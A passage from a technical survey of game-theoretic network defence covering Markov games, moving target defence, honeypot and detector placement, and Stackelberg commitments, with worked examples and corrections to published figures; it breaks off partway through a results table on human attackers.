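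Independent mixtures can also be harder to optimise. In *Computing mixed strategies equilibria in presence of switching costs*, Liuzzi, Locatelli and colleagues (2020) prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The difficulty comes from the products xᵢxⱼ. Leading commercial solvers could not solve the paper's test cases with 50 actions to optimality, so Liuzzi and colleagues developed a specialised search method. Requiring independence is also awkward in practice. In their example of a guard who patrols five sites, the guard may check site A, then draw the most distant site and have to walk past a nearer one on the way. A strategy that depends on the guard's position can take the distances into account.

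Tsodikovich and colleagues also bound the loss from drawing actions independently. If switching costs are the same in both directions, the best independent mixture improves on the worst possible outcome by at least half as much as the best strategy that uses the last action. In a wider class of games, where payoffs may depend on the last action in any way, it improves by at least a quarter as much. The actual loss can be much smaller. In the hiding game it is at most about 0.006, on a value close to 1. (The paper prints 37/2088, or 0.018, but its own formulas give the lower figure.) When each player has only two actions, there is no loss. In the two-route network with hosts worth 6 and 3, the defender should keep guarding route A two-thirds of the time if the switching cost is below 2.25, and guard it permanently if the cost is higher.

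Wachter and colleagues relax the principle for attackers who need time to act. Their defender repeats the last action with probability θ and otherwise draws a new one from the mixture, which reduces switching costs by the fraction θ. Information that is k rounds old retains θᵏ of its usefulness to the attacker. In their example with three actions, the defender loses 6.97 per round under the standard equilibrium, including 0.88 from switching. Including switching costs in the optimisation lowers the total to 6.72. If the attacker's information is three rounds old, θ = 0.149 lowers it further to 6.67.

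That choice of θ is cautious, since θ = 0.37 would give about 6.64 in the same example. Even so, most of the saving comes from counting the switching costs, and less comes from the delay. The defender can rely on the delay only if the attacker cannot see the current configuration before striking.

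## Games in which the players' own actions change the state

When a player's action can change the state, the discounted future value in Shapley's equation can differ from one entry of the matrix to another, whereas with uncontrolled transitions it is the same in every entry and cancels. The defender therefore cannot solve the current stage game without knowing the values of later states.

A reconfiguration cost makes the honeypot's position part of the state, so moving the honeypot changes the state. Players can also change the state more directly, by disconnecting hosts, switching encryption keys or capturing machines.

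### Disconnecting a host

Suppose the defender of the five-node network can disconnect node 2, which lowers the defender's payoff by k per stage because users lose whatever node 2 provides. The disconnection takes effect at once, before the attack, and nothing else changes the graph. With Sayed and colleagues' published payoffs, the defender gets −126 per stage on the full graph and 907 without node 2, before subtracting k. Disconnecting is therefore better for the defender if 907 − k is more than −126, so k must be below about 1,033.

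The defender can make this decision without looking ahead, because the cost and the benefit fall in the same stage. Looking ahead matters if the disconnection takes one stage to work but the cost starts immediately. A myopic defender would then never disconnect node 2, because doing so costs k now and improves nothing now. With γ = 0.9, a defender who looks ahead compares a discounted total cost of 10k with a gain of 1,033 in every stage after the first, a discounted total of 9,300. Disconnecting is then worthwhile if k is below 930.

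Foresight also matters if the defender can remove node 2 permanently for a one-off price. When nothing else changes the graph, the gain of 1,033 per stage is worth 10,333 over the whole engagement, so the defender should accept any lower price. If nodes may also leave by themselves, with the probabilities from the 2023 formula, the graph is worth 3,570 before the removal and 9,070 after it, so the defender should pay at most 5,500. With the 2026 probabilities, the limit is about 6,240. A myopic defender would refuse any price above 1,033 in all three cases. The probabilities of topology changes affect this decision, although they did not affect where to put a freely movable honeypot.

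These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that the attacker must attack. If the attacker can stay out, disconnecting node 2 improves the defender's position by only about 126 per stage, so k would have to be below that. Oddly, the assumption also makes it better for the defender to leave node 1 connected, even though disconnecting both nodes would close every path. This is because, in the model, an attacker forced to run into a honeypot is worth 907 per stage to the defender.

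### States that record the attacker's progress

*Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002) presents an early stochastic game for network security in which the state describes the attacker's progress. The game models a public web server, a file server and a workstation. For each machine, the state lists the running software, whether the attacker has taken over a user account, and whether the attacker has stolen or corrupted data. The state also includes the traffic on four links. This gives about 4 billion possible states, from which Lye and Wing pick 18 that belong to three attack scenarios.

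In the most damaging scenario, the attacker breaks into the web server through its file-transfer service and installs a sniffer, a program that records passwords. The attacker then cracks the workstation's administrator password, with a 0.9 probability of success, and copies financial data. The administrator can restart services, remove compromised accounts or install a sniffer detector. Lye and Wing measure most payoffs in minutes of repair work, such as the 10 minutes needed to restart the web service. They assigned the stolen data a value of 999 and chose the transition probabilities by intuition.

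The solution gives the expected future damage from each state:

| State | Attacker's value | Administrator's value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 210 | −207 |
| Sniffer on the web server | 716 | −715 |
| Workstation compromised | 1,066 | −1,049 |
| Workstation data stolen | 94 | −74 |

The attacker's value falls after the theft because it counts only future gains. Just before the theft, it is 999 plus the discounted value of the next state, which fits a discount factor of about 0.7. The sniffer does little damage by itself, but it raises the attacker's value from about 200 to 716. An administrator who looked only at immediate damage would give low priority to removing the sniffer.

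The two players' values differ slightly because some actions cost one player more or less than they bring the other. The game is therefore not zero-sum and may have several equilibria. Lye and Wing found one with a non-linear program, which took about 45 minutes on a 2002 computer. After a break-in through the web service, the administrator removes the compromised account with probability 0.67, installs a detector with probability 0.19 and otherwise does nothing. (If one ignores the option of doing nothing, the first two probabilities become 0.78 and 0.22. The paper gives 0.88 and 0.22, which add up to more than 1.)

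In *Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense for Strategic Detection of Threats*, Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues (2018) derive both the states and the payoffs from an attack graph. Their cloud network has a directory server, a web server and a file-transfer (FTP) server. The attacker starts on the directory server and wants full control of the FTP server, either directly or through the web server. The defender moves intrusion detectors because running them all constantly would slow the network.

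The game has four states:

- s₀: the attacker can try to exploit the directory server;
- s₁: the attacker can try the web server or the FTP server;
- s₂: the attacker has the web server and can try the FTP server;
- s₃: the attacker has the FTP server, and the game ends with a large loss for the defender.

The payoffs come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public standard for rating software flaws. An undetected exploit costs the defender its impact score, which is 7 for the web server and 10 for the FTP server. A detected exploit earns the defender the same amount. Monitoring the web server costs 2 and monitoring the FTP server costs 3. In s₁, the defender's payoffs are:

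| | Attacker waits | Attacker tries web server | Attacker tries FTP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | −7 | −10 |
| Monitor web server | −2 | 5 | −10 |
| Monitor FTP server | −3 | −10 | 7 |

(By these rules, monitoring the web server while the attacker tries the FTP server should give −12, not −10.)

The actions also affect the next state. If the attacker exploits the directory server in s₀ and nobody is monitoring it, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 and the game moves to s₁. Otherwise it stays in s₀. Chowdhary and colleagues base this probability on the scoring system's rating of how easy the flaw is to exploit.

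In s₁, looking ahead changes the defender's policy by only about five percentage points. If s₁ is solved as a one-shot game, the defender monitors nothing 5% of the time, the web server 50% and the FTP server 45%. In the full game with γ = 0.8, the defender always monitors one of the two, choosing the web server 54.7% of the time and the FTP server 45.3%. Monitoring nothing is riskier in the full game because it may lead to the final state. In s₂ the defender always monitors the FTP server, while in s₀ it leaves the directory server unmonitored 40% of the time. The defender can thus save resources near the entry point, but not near the target.

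Chowdhary and colleagues report that the look-ahead policy does better overall than two baselines, the best fixed placement and a uniformly random one, though not in every state. There is nothing to decide in s₃, and in s₂ the look-ahead policy at γ = 0.8 is itself a fixed placement, so the best fixed placement does equally well there. The advantage is small near γ = 0.5 and larger near 0.85, where the loss in the final state weighs more heavily. These results don't measure the benefit of foresight, because the baselines don't include the myopic equilibrium. The look-ahead policy could have beaten both baselines just by using a good mixture for the current stage.

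They also built a larger test network from virtual machines used in a student cyber-defence competition. In one state, the defender could run two of five detectors, and the equilibrium strategy again did better than choosing uniformly at random. This test has the same limitation.

Some games of this type have very few states. In the flow-control game in *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), the state records only whether an intrusion has started, whether the game is over, and how many defensive actions the defender has left. The attacker decides when to start. Each defensive action, such as blocking suspicious traffic, raises the chance that the intrusion will end in later stages. Acting on a false alarm lowers the defender's payoff immediately and leaves one fewer action for a real intrusion. The defender therefore has a reason to wait that is not reflected in the current payoff.

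### Compromises that make others likelier

In the models above, capturing a machine gives the attacker new places to attack. It can also make attacks that were already possible more likely to succeed, for example because the captured machine holds data about its neighbours. Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2009) study this kind of dependence between nodes, as well as dependence between the nodes' values, in *Stochastic games for security in networks with interdependent nodes*.

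Each node is either compromised or not, so a network of n nodes has 2ⁿ states. At each stage, the attacker attacks one node and the defender guards one. The probability that the attack succeeds falls linearly as the node gets more support from itself and its healthy neighbours. For an unguarded node, it falls from 0.7 with no support to 0.4 with full support. For a guarded node, it falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

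Nguyen and colleagues give a worked example with three nodes. Node 1 gets 70% of its support from itself, 20% from node 2 and 10% from node 3. If node 2 falls, the chance of breaking into node 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.46 when node 1 is unguarded and from 0.20 to 0.26 when it is guarded. The nodes' effective values are 11, 7 and 22. A failed attack ends the game with probability 0.3, and this probability replaces the discount factor. If some nodes are already compromised, a failed attack may also lead the defender to restore all of them.

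While all three nodes are healthy, a myopic attacker would always attack node 3. Even when guarded, node 3 gives an expected gain of 0.23 × 22 = 5.06, more than the 0.40 × 11 = 4.4 from an unguarded node 1. Node 3 has only 90% support, so attacks on it succeed slightly more often than they would with full support. A myopic defender would therefore always guard node 3.

In the full game, the attacker attacks node 1 61% of the time and node 3 39% of the time, and the defender guards node 1 7% of the time. An attacker who takes node 1 first can still go after node 3, the most valuable node, and can expect to gain another 18.0, compared with 15.8 after taking node 3 first. Foresight therefore changes the attacker's plan greatly but the defender's only slightly. If the defender always guarded node 3 while all the nodes were healthy, the attacker's total gain would rise from 19.6 to about 20.1,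 or by less than 3%.

### When only the defender changes the state

Moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing the system, is a single-controller game if the attacker's actions don't affect those changes.

In *Single Controller Stochastic Games for Optimized Moving Target Defense*, Eldosouky, Saad and Niyato (2016) apply this idea to a wireless sensor network. The sensors send encrypted data to a base station while an eavesdropper tries to find the key by testing every possibility. Long keys would defeat the eavesdropper but drain the sensors' batteries. The base station therefore uses short keys and changes them before the eavesdropper can test every possible key.

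The state is the current combination of encryption technique and key. With N techniques and M keys for each, there are K = N × M states. At each stage, the base station picks the next combination, and the game moves there with certainty. The eavesdropper picks a technique to attack. Each player's own energy use, among other things, also lowers its payoff, so the game is not zero-sum.

To find an equilibrium, Eldosouky and colleagues turn the game into a one-shot bimatrix game, which has a separate payoff table for each player:

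1. List every pure stationary strategy, which is a plan that names one action for each state.
2. For each pair of plans, add up the defender's discounted payoffs over the whole game, and sum the results over the possible starting states.
3. For the attacker, add up only the immediate payoffs in each state.
4. Find an equilibrium of the two tables.
5. For each state, add up the probabilities of all the plans that choose the same action there.

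Because the attacker cannot influence the next state, its best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate payoff.

The drawback is that the number of plans grows quickly with the number of states. The defender has K actions in each of K states, and so Kᴷ plans, while the attacker has Nᴷ. Two techniques with two keys each give four states, so the defender has 4⁴ = 256 plans and the attacker has 2⁴ = 16. With ten states, the defender would have ten billion plans.

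In the simulations, the defender keeps the same key at most 2% of the time. Compared with a uniformly random choice, its expected payoff is about 5% to 40% higher at a discount factor of 0.75, depending on the state, and 20% to more than 40% higher at discount factors above 0.95. The defender moves partly because the payoffs include a bonus of 5 for a new key and 10 for a new technique. The state does not record how many keys the eavesdropper has already tested, so the model assumes the benefit of moving instead of deriving it.

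The defence cost creates a similar problem. Eldosouky and colleagues make it grow with the number of consecutive changes, n, either as q × n or as q × ln(n + 1), where q scales the cost. The linear version lowers the defender's payoff considerably, while the logarithmic version barely changes it. Eldosouky and colleagues show that the total payoff stays finite and conclude that the game still has an equilibrium. But the payoff depends on n, which is not part of the state, so the theorem on stationary equilibria doesn't apply directly, and the defender may do better with a strategy that takes n into account.

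*A Stackelberg Game and Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, uses the attacker's knowledge to derive the benefit of moving. The attacker sees the previous configuration, knows the defender's switching probabilities and attacks the most likely next configuration. The defender loses 1 if the attacker guesses correctly, and each switch carries its own loss. Because the attacker's response is so simple, the defender's problem is a Markov decision process.

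Under the best strategy, the defender in each configuration chooses with equal probability among a certain number of next configurations, those with the lowest sum of switching cost and discounted future cost, and never uses the others. In an example with ten configurations and a discount factor of 0.5, a defender in configuration 5 sometimes moves to configuration 2 but never to configuration 7, even though the switching cost is 0.39 for configuration 2 and only 0.30 for configuration 7. The expected future cost is 0.86 from configuration 2 and 1.52 from configuration 7, so the totals after discounting are 0.82 and 1.06.

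Feng and colleagues also solve the case in which the defender can switch from any configuration to m others, each at the same switching cost c. If c is more than 1, the defender should never move. If c is less than 1, the defender should choose uniformly among the m + 1 options, including staying put, for an average cost of (1 + mc)/(m + 1) per stage. For given m and c, the total number of configurations does not affect this cost. With c = 0.5, the average cost per stage is 0.625 for four configurations that can each reach three others, and 0.667 for eight that can each reach two.

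### One linear program for single-controller games

If a single-controller game is zero-sum, the defender can avoid the K to the power K plans and solve everything with one linear program. Suppose the defender controls the transitions, so the probability of the next state is P(s′ | s, d). For each state s and action d, let z(s, d) be the expected discounted number of stages in which the state is s and the defender plays d. A visit at stage t counts as γᵗ. Let u(s) be the total discounted payoff that the defender collects in state s. The program is:

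- maximise Σ u(s) over all states;
- subject to u(s) ≤ Σ R(s, d, a) z(s, d), summed over d, for every state s and every attack a;
- with Σ z(s′, d), summed over d, equal to b(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, d) z(s, d), summed over s and d, for every state s′;
- and every z(s, d) ≥ 0.

Here b(s′) is the probability that the game starts in s′. In the second line, the attacker chooses the most harmful attack in each state and considers nothing else, because attacks do not influence the next state. The third line balances the visits, because the game can be in s′ only if it started there or moved there. The defender's probability of playing d in state s is z(s, d) divided by the total for that state. If b is positive for every state, the solution gives an optimal strategy for all of them.

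The delayed disconnection of node 2 is a small example. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits add up to 10. If the defender disconnects node 2 immediately, one of these visits is to the full graph and nine are to the graph without node 2. The total payoff is −126 + 9 × 907 − 10k, or about 8,037 − 10k. Leaving node 2 connected gives −1,263. The two payoffs are equal at k = 930, as before.

With ten states and ten actions in each, the program has 100 z's and ten u's instead of ten billion plans. The method fails if the attacker also affects the transitions, because the number of visits to each state then depends on products of the two players' probabilities and the constraints are no longer linear. The defender can still use value iteration in that case.

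### Topology and foothold in one state

For a real intrusion into a changing network, the state should include both the attack graph and the attacker's foothold, meaning the machines the attacker already controls. If each of n hosts can be absent, present and clean, or present and compromised, there are 3ⁿ states. With 20 hosts, there are about 3.5 billion states, compared with about a million attack graphs. If a compromised host can leave and come back with the attacker still on it, each host has four conditions, and the total rises to about 1.1 trillion.

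A model can reduce the number of states by recording only the attacker's furthest position. With 20 hosts and one entry node, this gives at most about 22 million states. But if the host at that position leaves the network, the model has no record of which other machines the attacker can fall back on.

If the attacker keeps its foothold when the topology changes, planning ahead is useful even when neither player can influence the topology. In one version of the five-node example, the attacker takes one edge per stage and continues from the node it has reached. The attack lasts two stages, with γ = 0.9, and the defender can move its one honeypot freely. If the honeypot catches the attacker, the attack ends without loss. Otherwise, the defender loses the value of the node the attacker has taken.

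In the first stage, the attacker goes to node 1, worth 20, or node 2, worth 30. A myopic defender puts the honeypot on 0→1 with probability 0.40 and on 0→2 with probability 0.60, which limits the expected loss in that stage to 12. But from node 2, the attacker can go on to either target. The defender can guard only one of the two edges and expects to lose another 50, so the total loss from losing node 2 is 30 + 0.9 × 50 = 75. If the attacker takes node 1 instead, the defender loses only 20, because the defender can then put the honeypot on 1→3, the only way forward.

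What happens to the network between the two stages changes these figures:

| Change before the second stage | Best probabilities for 0→1 and 0→2 | Expected loss | Loss with myopic first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 2 leaves, with the attacker's foothold on it | 0.40, 0.60 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| No change | 0.21, 0.79 | 15.8 | 30.0 |
| A link from node 1 to node 4 appears | 0.46, 0.54 | 34.8 | 39.0 |

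The best placement differs across the three rows, even though the current attack graph is the same in all of them. If the attacker always had to start the second stage from node 0, whether caught or not, the myopic probabilities would be optimal in every case. A foothold on node 1 is nearly harmless in the current graph but becomes dangerous if a second target is about to come within reach. The myopic policy does worst relative to the optimum when the topology stays the same, so in this example most of the benefit of foresight comes from accounting for the foothold, and less from anticipating changes in topology.

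In the network-segmentation game that Hammar describes, the state includes both the network's topology and the attacker's foothold in it. The network is a set of virtual machines divided into zones. For each machine, the state records its zone, whether the attacker has discovered it and whether the attacker has compromised it. The defender can move a machine to another zone, change its access rules or shut it down. Each of these actions removes the attacker from that machine only and may interrupt services that depend on it. The defender's payoff is the value of the running services minus penalties for intrusions and for the defender's own actions.

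Since the attacker must discover a machine before compromising it, each machine has three possible conditions in each zone. Ten machines and four zones would give 12¹⁰ states, or about 62 billion. Hammar therefore uses a learning method in which each player repeatedly trains against the opponent's past strategies. He trains the strategies in a simulation, then tests them in a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the network that runs real software. An action that takes minutes in the twin takes milliseconds in the simulation. The learned strategies stabilized and performed almost as well in the twin as in the simulation, but Hammar has not tried them on a live network.

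In this game, only the defender changes the topology. A model of a military network would also need to include hosts that leave on their own. Huang and Zhu's time-expanded network lets the attacker keep control of machines as links appear and disappear, but its attacker follows a fixed rule. The 2026 model by Sayed and colleagues has a strategic attacker and hosts that leave, but the attacker's foothold does not carry over from one graph to the next.

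## Equilibria when the players' interests are not strictly opposed

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. This is reasonable for damage in a war, where each side wants to hurt the other, but odd when a player's loss comes from its own actions. In the payoff formula of Sayed and colleagues, the attacker gains 2 whenever the defender deploys a honeypot, and the defender gains 3 for every node on the attacker's path. In the cloud game that Chowdhary and colleagues published in 2018, an attacker who does nothing while the defender monitors the web server gains 2, because monitoring slows the network down. The same four researchers dropped the zero-sum assumption in *General Sum Markov Games for Strategic Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019). They argue that an attacker does not care how well the cloud serves its customers,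 so their new game is general-sum, which means that the two payoffs can add up to anything.

### Costs that cancel

If each side simply pays for its own actions, the zero-sum model of the stage game gives the right strategies anyway. Let G(d, a) be the part of the formula that covers capture and escape, Cap · K − Esc · F. With separate costs,

- the defender receives G(d, a) − C_d · |d|,
- the attacker receives −G(d, a) − C_a · |a|.

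The defender's payoff no longer includes the term C_a · |a|. That term depends only on the attacker's path, so against any given path, removing it lowers the payoff of every placement by the same amount, and the defender ranks the placements as before. Likewise, the attacker's payoff omits a term that depends only on the placement. Neither player's best responses change, so the Nash equilibria are the same as in the zero-sum game.

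Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, prove this as a general lemma, which they call well known but could not find a proof of. Their version also allows either player's payoffs to be multiplied by a positive number. So if an attacker cares half as much as the defender about the same damage, the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one in which the attacker's costs count double.

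On the full graph of the five-node example, the equilibrium mixed strategies stay the same and only the payoffs change. The defender gets −135.3 instead of −126.3, because it no longer gains the attacker's path cost of 9, and the attacker gets 124.3. The equivalence also holds for the whole Markov game if the players' actions don't affect the transitions. Each player's future payoff is then a constant in each state, so it doesn't change the equilibrium strategies, even though the two players' constants no longer add up to zero.

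The equivalence fails when the players disagree about how much one outcome is worth relative to another. The formula assumes that a captured attacker loses as much as the defender gains, which is ten times the node's value. If a captured attacker instead gets nothing for that node, a honeypot on the last edge of a path reduces the attacker's payoff by 500 rather than 1,500. To keep the attacker indifferent between the three paths, the defender must then use 1→3, 2→3 and 2→4 with probabilities 0.267, 0.367 and 0.367, instead of 0.311, 0.344 and 0.344. The change is small here, but adjusting the costs would not remove it.

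Heyman and Gupta give an algorithm that checks whether a game is equivalent to a zero-sum game and, if so, finds that zero-sum game. Its running time grows with mn, the number of entries in an m × n payoff table, whereas an older test takes time proportional to m³n³. For ten placements and four paths, mn is 40 and m³n³ is 64,000.

### Where the cancellation fails

The lemma is about Nash equilibria, in which neither player announces anything. Suppose that only route A of the two-route network is left, and that it leads to a host worth 6. The attacker can stay out or attack at a cost of 3, and running the honeypot costs the defender 8. The honeypot costs more than the loss it would prevent, so the defender does better without it whatever the attacker does. In the only Nash equilibrium, with separate costs or in the zero-sum version, the defender leaves the host unguarded, the attacker always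 attacks, and the defender loses 6.

If the defender publicly commits to running the honeypot half the time, attacking yields 6 × 0.5 − 3 = 0, so the attacker has no reason to attack, and the defender loses only 8 × 0.5 = 4. In the zero-sum version this commitment would be a mistake, because the attacker's loss of 3 from attacking counts as a gain for the defender, who would forgo it by deterring the attack. Two games can thus have identical Nash equilibria and different best commitments. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) notes that strategic equivalence has several definitions, depending on what one wants to preserve.

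Transitions that depend on the players' actions cause a similar problem. Suppose the defender of the five-node network can add a worthless relay behind the entry node for a one-time cost of 20, lengthening every path by one node from the next stage on. In the zero-sum game, the attacker's extra cost of 3 per stage is worth 0.9 × 3 × 10 = 27 to the defender, so the defender adds the relay. With separate costs, the relay doesn't benefit the defender. More generally, the two players' future values sum to the negative of their combined future costs. If those costs differ between states and the actions influence which state comes next, the extra terms no longer cancel.

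### Stationary Nash equilibria

The natural counterpart of Shapley's solution in a general-sum Markov game is a stationary Nash equilibrium. Ozdaglar and colleagues define it as a pair of stationary strategies such that, from any starting state, neither player can raise its expected discounted payoff by switching to another stationary strategy. Switching to a strategy that depends on past play would not help either, because a player with a stationary opponent faces a Markov decision process that always has a stationary optimal strategy.

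Fink and Takahashi proved independently in 1964 that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has such an equilibrium. Their result does not establish how many there are. In the following invented stage game, an intruder wants a ransom and so has an interest in keeping the network running. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the intruder's.

| | Intruder careful | Intruder aggressive |
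|---|---|---|
| Network open | −3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Network restricted | −2, 1 | −8, −1 |

A restricted network and a careful intruder form an equilibrium, because each is the best reply to the other. An open network and an aggressive intruder form another. The defender prefers the first and the intruder the second. If each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, the network goes down and the payoffs are −8 and −1, the worst outcome for both. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any optimal strategy for one player, paired with any optimal strategy for the other, gives the same value.

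In a Markov game, ambiguity about which equilibrium the players will reach in a later state also affects earlier states. The equilibrium they expect in the later state determines what that state is worth to them, and therefore what they do now. Shapley's iteration replaces each matrix game with its value, but a general-sum game has no single value to use.

Computing even one equilibrium can be hard. Heyman and Gupta cite the result that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. A two-player Markov game with one state is such a game, so the result applies to Markov games too. The Lemke–Howson algorithm always finds an equilibrium, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. This is not a problem for a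 table with five rows and three columns, but it could be for a large network with several honeypots.

The players also cannot count on finding an equilibrium through experience. In fictitious play, each player keeps responding to the average of the opponent's past actions. This converges in zero-sum games, as Ozdaglar and colleagues recount, but in 1964 Shapley found a general-sum game in which it does not.

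### Committing first

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds optimally. The usual version for security, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that a follower who is indifferent between responses chooses the one best for the leader. The leader can usually bring about this choice by changing the probabilities in its strategy very slightly.

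Modelling the defender as the leader makes sense because a randomised defence may run for months, and an attacker who watches for long enough will learn how often each edge has a honeypot, even without knowing where the honeypot is today. Sengupta and colleagues therefore use Nash equilibrium for an attacker who knows nothing about the placement strategy and Stackelberg equilibrium for one who knows it.

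In the version of the five-node example where a captured attacker merely gets nothing, the attacker takes each path a third of the time in the Nash equilibrium, and the defender gets −135. Under the defender's equilibrium mixture, the defender gets −202 if the attacker takes 0→1→3 and −102 if the attacker takes either path through node 2. A defender who can commit moves a very small amount of probability from 2→3 to 1→3. The attacker then strictly prefers 0→2→3, and the defender's payoff rises to almost −102. The whole improvement of 33 comes from changing which path the attacker takes, since the defender's placements hardly change.

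If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the same one-shot game, because it could always commit to its equilibrium mixture. The leader's best commitment is also easier to compute. For each of the follower's actions (three in the five-node example), the leader solves a linear program to find its best mixture that makes that action a best response, then keeps the best of the results.

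Sengupta and colleagues state a lemma that every Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium if, in every state, the defender can deploy any subset of each set of detectors available to it. The defender then need not choose between the two concepts. The result comes from security games whose payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether the defender has covered it. The lemma can fail when deployment has a cost. The defender with the honeypot costing 8 can deploy it or leave it out, so the subset condition holds. Yet the defender's best commitment is to run the honeypot half the time, which is not part of any Nash equilibrium. The cloud game was made general-sum because monitoring has a cost, so the lemma seems to need a further condition there.

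### Promises that need memory

A leader in a general-sum Markov game can lose a lot by using a stationary strategy, because the leader then cannot reward or punish the follower for earlier actions. In a zero-sum Markov game, the defender loses nothing by using one.

Suppose an intruder can either use a company's machines to mine cryptocurrency, which brings the intruder 1 per stage and costs the company 1, or steal data, which brings the intruder 3 and costs the company 10. Locking the machines down stops both and costs the company 4 per stage. If the company locks down with the same probability at every stage, theft brings the intruder more than mining unless that probability is 1. The company's best stationary commitment is therefore a permanent lockdown, which costs 4 per stage.

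If the company's strategy can depend on past play, it can commit to leaving the machines open until the first theft and locking them down forever afterwards. With γ = 0.9, mining forever is worth 10 to the intruder and a single theft only 3, so the intruder mines and the company loses 1 per stage, for a total discounted loss of 10. Restricting the company to stationary strategies raises that loss to 40.

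The threat works only if the intruder believes it, since the company would rather not carry it out after a theft. For the same reason, backward induction can miss the best commitment. It picks the defender's best action in each state once that state is reached, so it rules out useful threats that the defender would later prefer to drop. The company must also be able to tell mining from theft, because it can't reward or punish what the attacker did without learning what that was.

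### Detectors in a cloud network

Sengupta and colleagues apply Stackelberg play to the same small cloud as in 2018. The attacker's gain from an exploit is again its impact score, but for the defender they also measure how each detector affects service quality. They flood a simulated network with traffic, run programs that exhaust its resources, and record the loss of bandwidth or the rise in processor use with and without the detector.

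Detection is imperfect in this version. Sengupta and colleagues give an example in which an exploit succeeds with probability 0.8 against the unmonitored directory server and 0.05 against the monitored web server. They find the defender's strategy by dynamic programming, so the strategy contains no threats that depend on remembering past play.

They compare it with choosing detectors uniformly at random and with the zero-sum strategy. The second comparison is more useful because it isolates the effect of giving the attacker its own payoffs, which the 2018 experiments could not do. They also ran the strategy on an emulated network, as in 2018, and report that it let the defender balance security against service quality in both settings. As in the zero-sum game, the defender can reduce monitoring far from the attacker's goal but not close to it, so this advice, at least, does not depend on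 assuming opposed interests.

### When to move as well as where

In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020), the defender chooses how long to wait between moves. The state is the system's configuration, such as an app's programming language and operating system. Three languages and two operating systems give up to six configurations. From configuration i, the defender moves to configuration j with probability pᵢⱼ, at a cost that depends on i and j, and the next period lasts τᵢ. Staying in the same configuration also has a cost, because the defender updates the system and regains control of it at the end of every period.

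An attack on a configuration takes a random amount of time, and it never succeeds if the configuration lacks the relevant flaw. After a successful attack, the attacker earns a certain amount per unit of time until the period ends, and the defender loses a possibly different amount. Attackers come in several types with different skills, and the defender knows only how common each type is. The attacker knows the defender's whole strategy and the previous configuration, but not the current one.

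A small example shows how the choice of configuration and the time between updates together affect the defender's cost. Suppose there are two configurations and each attack works on only one of them. An attack takes one hour or three hours with equal probability, a compromised system costs the defender 1 per hour, and each update costs 0.6 whether or not the configuration changes. If the defender picks each configuration at random with equal probability, the attacker guesses right half the time. The average cost per hour is then 0.60 with one hour between updates, 0.43 with two, 0.37 with three and 0.40 with four, so three hours is best. If the defender always keeps the same configuration, the average is at least 0.53. Alternating between the two in a fixed order is no better than keeping one, because the attacker knows the order.

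Li and colleagues minimise the defender's long-run average cost. Since periods differ in length, the problem is a semi-Markov decision process, which they convert into an ordinary Markov decision process and solve by value iteration. In tests with data from the National Vulnerability Database, their method did better than earlier ones. They restrict the defender to stationary strategies. This loses little here because the attacker is stealthy, so the defender usually can't tell whether an attack has succeeded and could not make threats that depend on it. For the same reason, the attacker's actions don't affect the next configuration, so it can treat each period separately.

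### An attacker who moves first

When the defender repairs damage instead of laying traps, it is more natural for the attacker to lead. *Dynamic Connectivity Game for Adversarial Internet of Battlefield Things Systems* (Abuzainab and Saad, 2017) models a military network of sensors, vehicles and robots. Devices that collect the same kind of information form a cluster and report to a cluster head. The heads report to a local sink, a more powerful node that serves one subarea, and the local sinks report to a global one. Both players' actions change the topology. At each stage the attacker disables one device or local sink, and the defender responds by deploying a new device or sink, appointing another cluster head or activating a spare sink.

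The attacker's payoff is the total weight of the disconnected nodes minus the cost of the attack. The defender's payoff also counts delays in delivering information and the cost of new equipment, so the game is not zero-sum. Abuzainab and Saad work backwards from the last stage to find a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium. At every stage the attacker chooses its attack probabilities, anticipating the defender's reply, and both players take later stages into account. They motivate this model with a defender who sees the attack before responding, as a real repair crew would if it knew which node it had lost. In their equations, however, the defender sees only the attacker's probabilities and chooses one response to all the attacks that might follow.

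The simulated network has 1,000 devices of seven types in five subareas, each with two local sinks. The main baseline is players who solve a new one-stage game at each stage. When attacking a sink takes little effort, these short-sighted attackers target only the five active sinks and disconnect an average of 141 sensors per stage. With three stages of foresight, the average is 107. With five stages, foresight reduces the number of disconnected sensors by 46%.

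Foresight also changes the attacker's behaviour, and the published explanation for this reduction is entirely about the attacker, who spreads its attacks over less important nodes, so the defence should not be credited with it. The attacker's probability of hitting the most valuable sink falls from 0.19 with one stage to 0.11 with three. The effect reverses when finding the active sink is expensive. Only far-sighted attackers then attack the sinks, and foresight increases the number of disconnected sensors by up to 14%. The paper's other main figure, a 43% reduction, is relative to an attacker who picks among the active sinks at random, and a defender cannot choose which of these attackers to face. Measuring the benefit of a far-sighted defence would require holding the attacker's strategy fixed and changing only the defender's.

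### Human attackers

All these equilibria assume an attacker who works out the best response. Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors*, recruited 18 people with experience of exploiting software and asked them to break into three vulnerable applications, each of which held a secret string called a flag. Each application had no defence, a filter from the intrusion detector Snort, or a honey-patch, which fixes the flaw but silently sends anyone who tries to exploit it to a decoy containing a fake flag. Over the three applications, the results were:

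| Defence | Captured the real flag | Captured the fake flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 17 | – |
| Snort filter | 11 of 16 | – |
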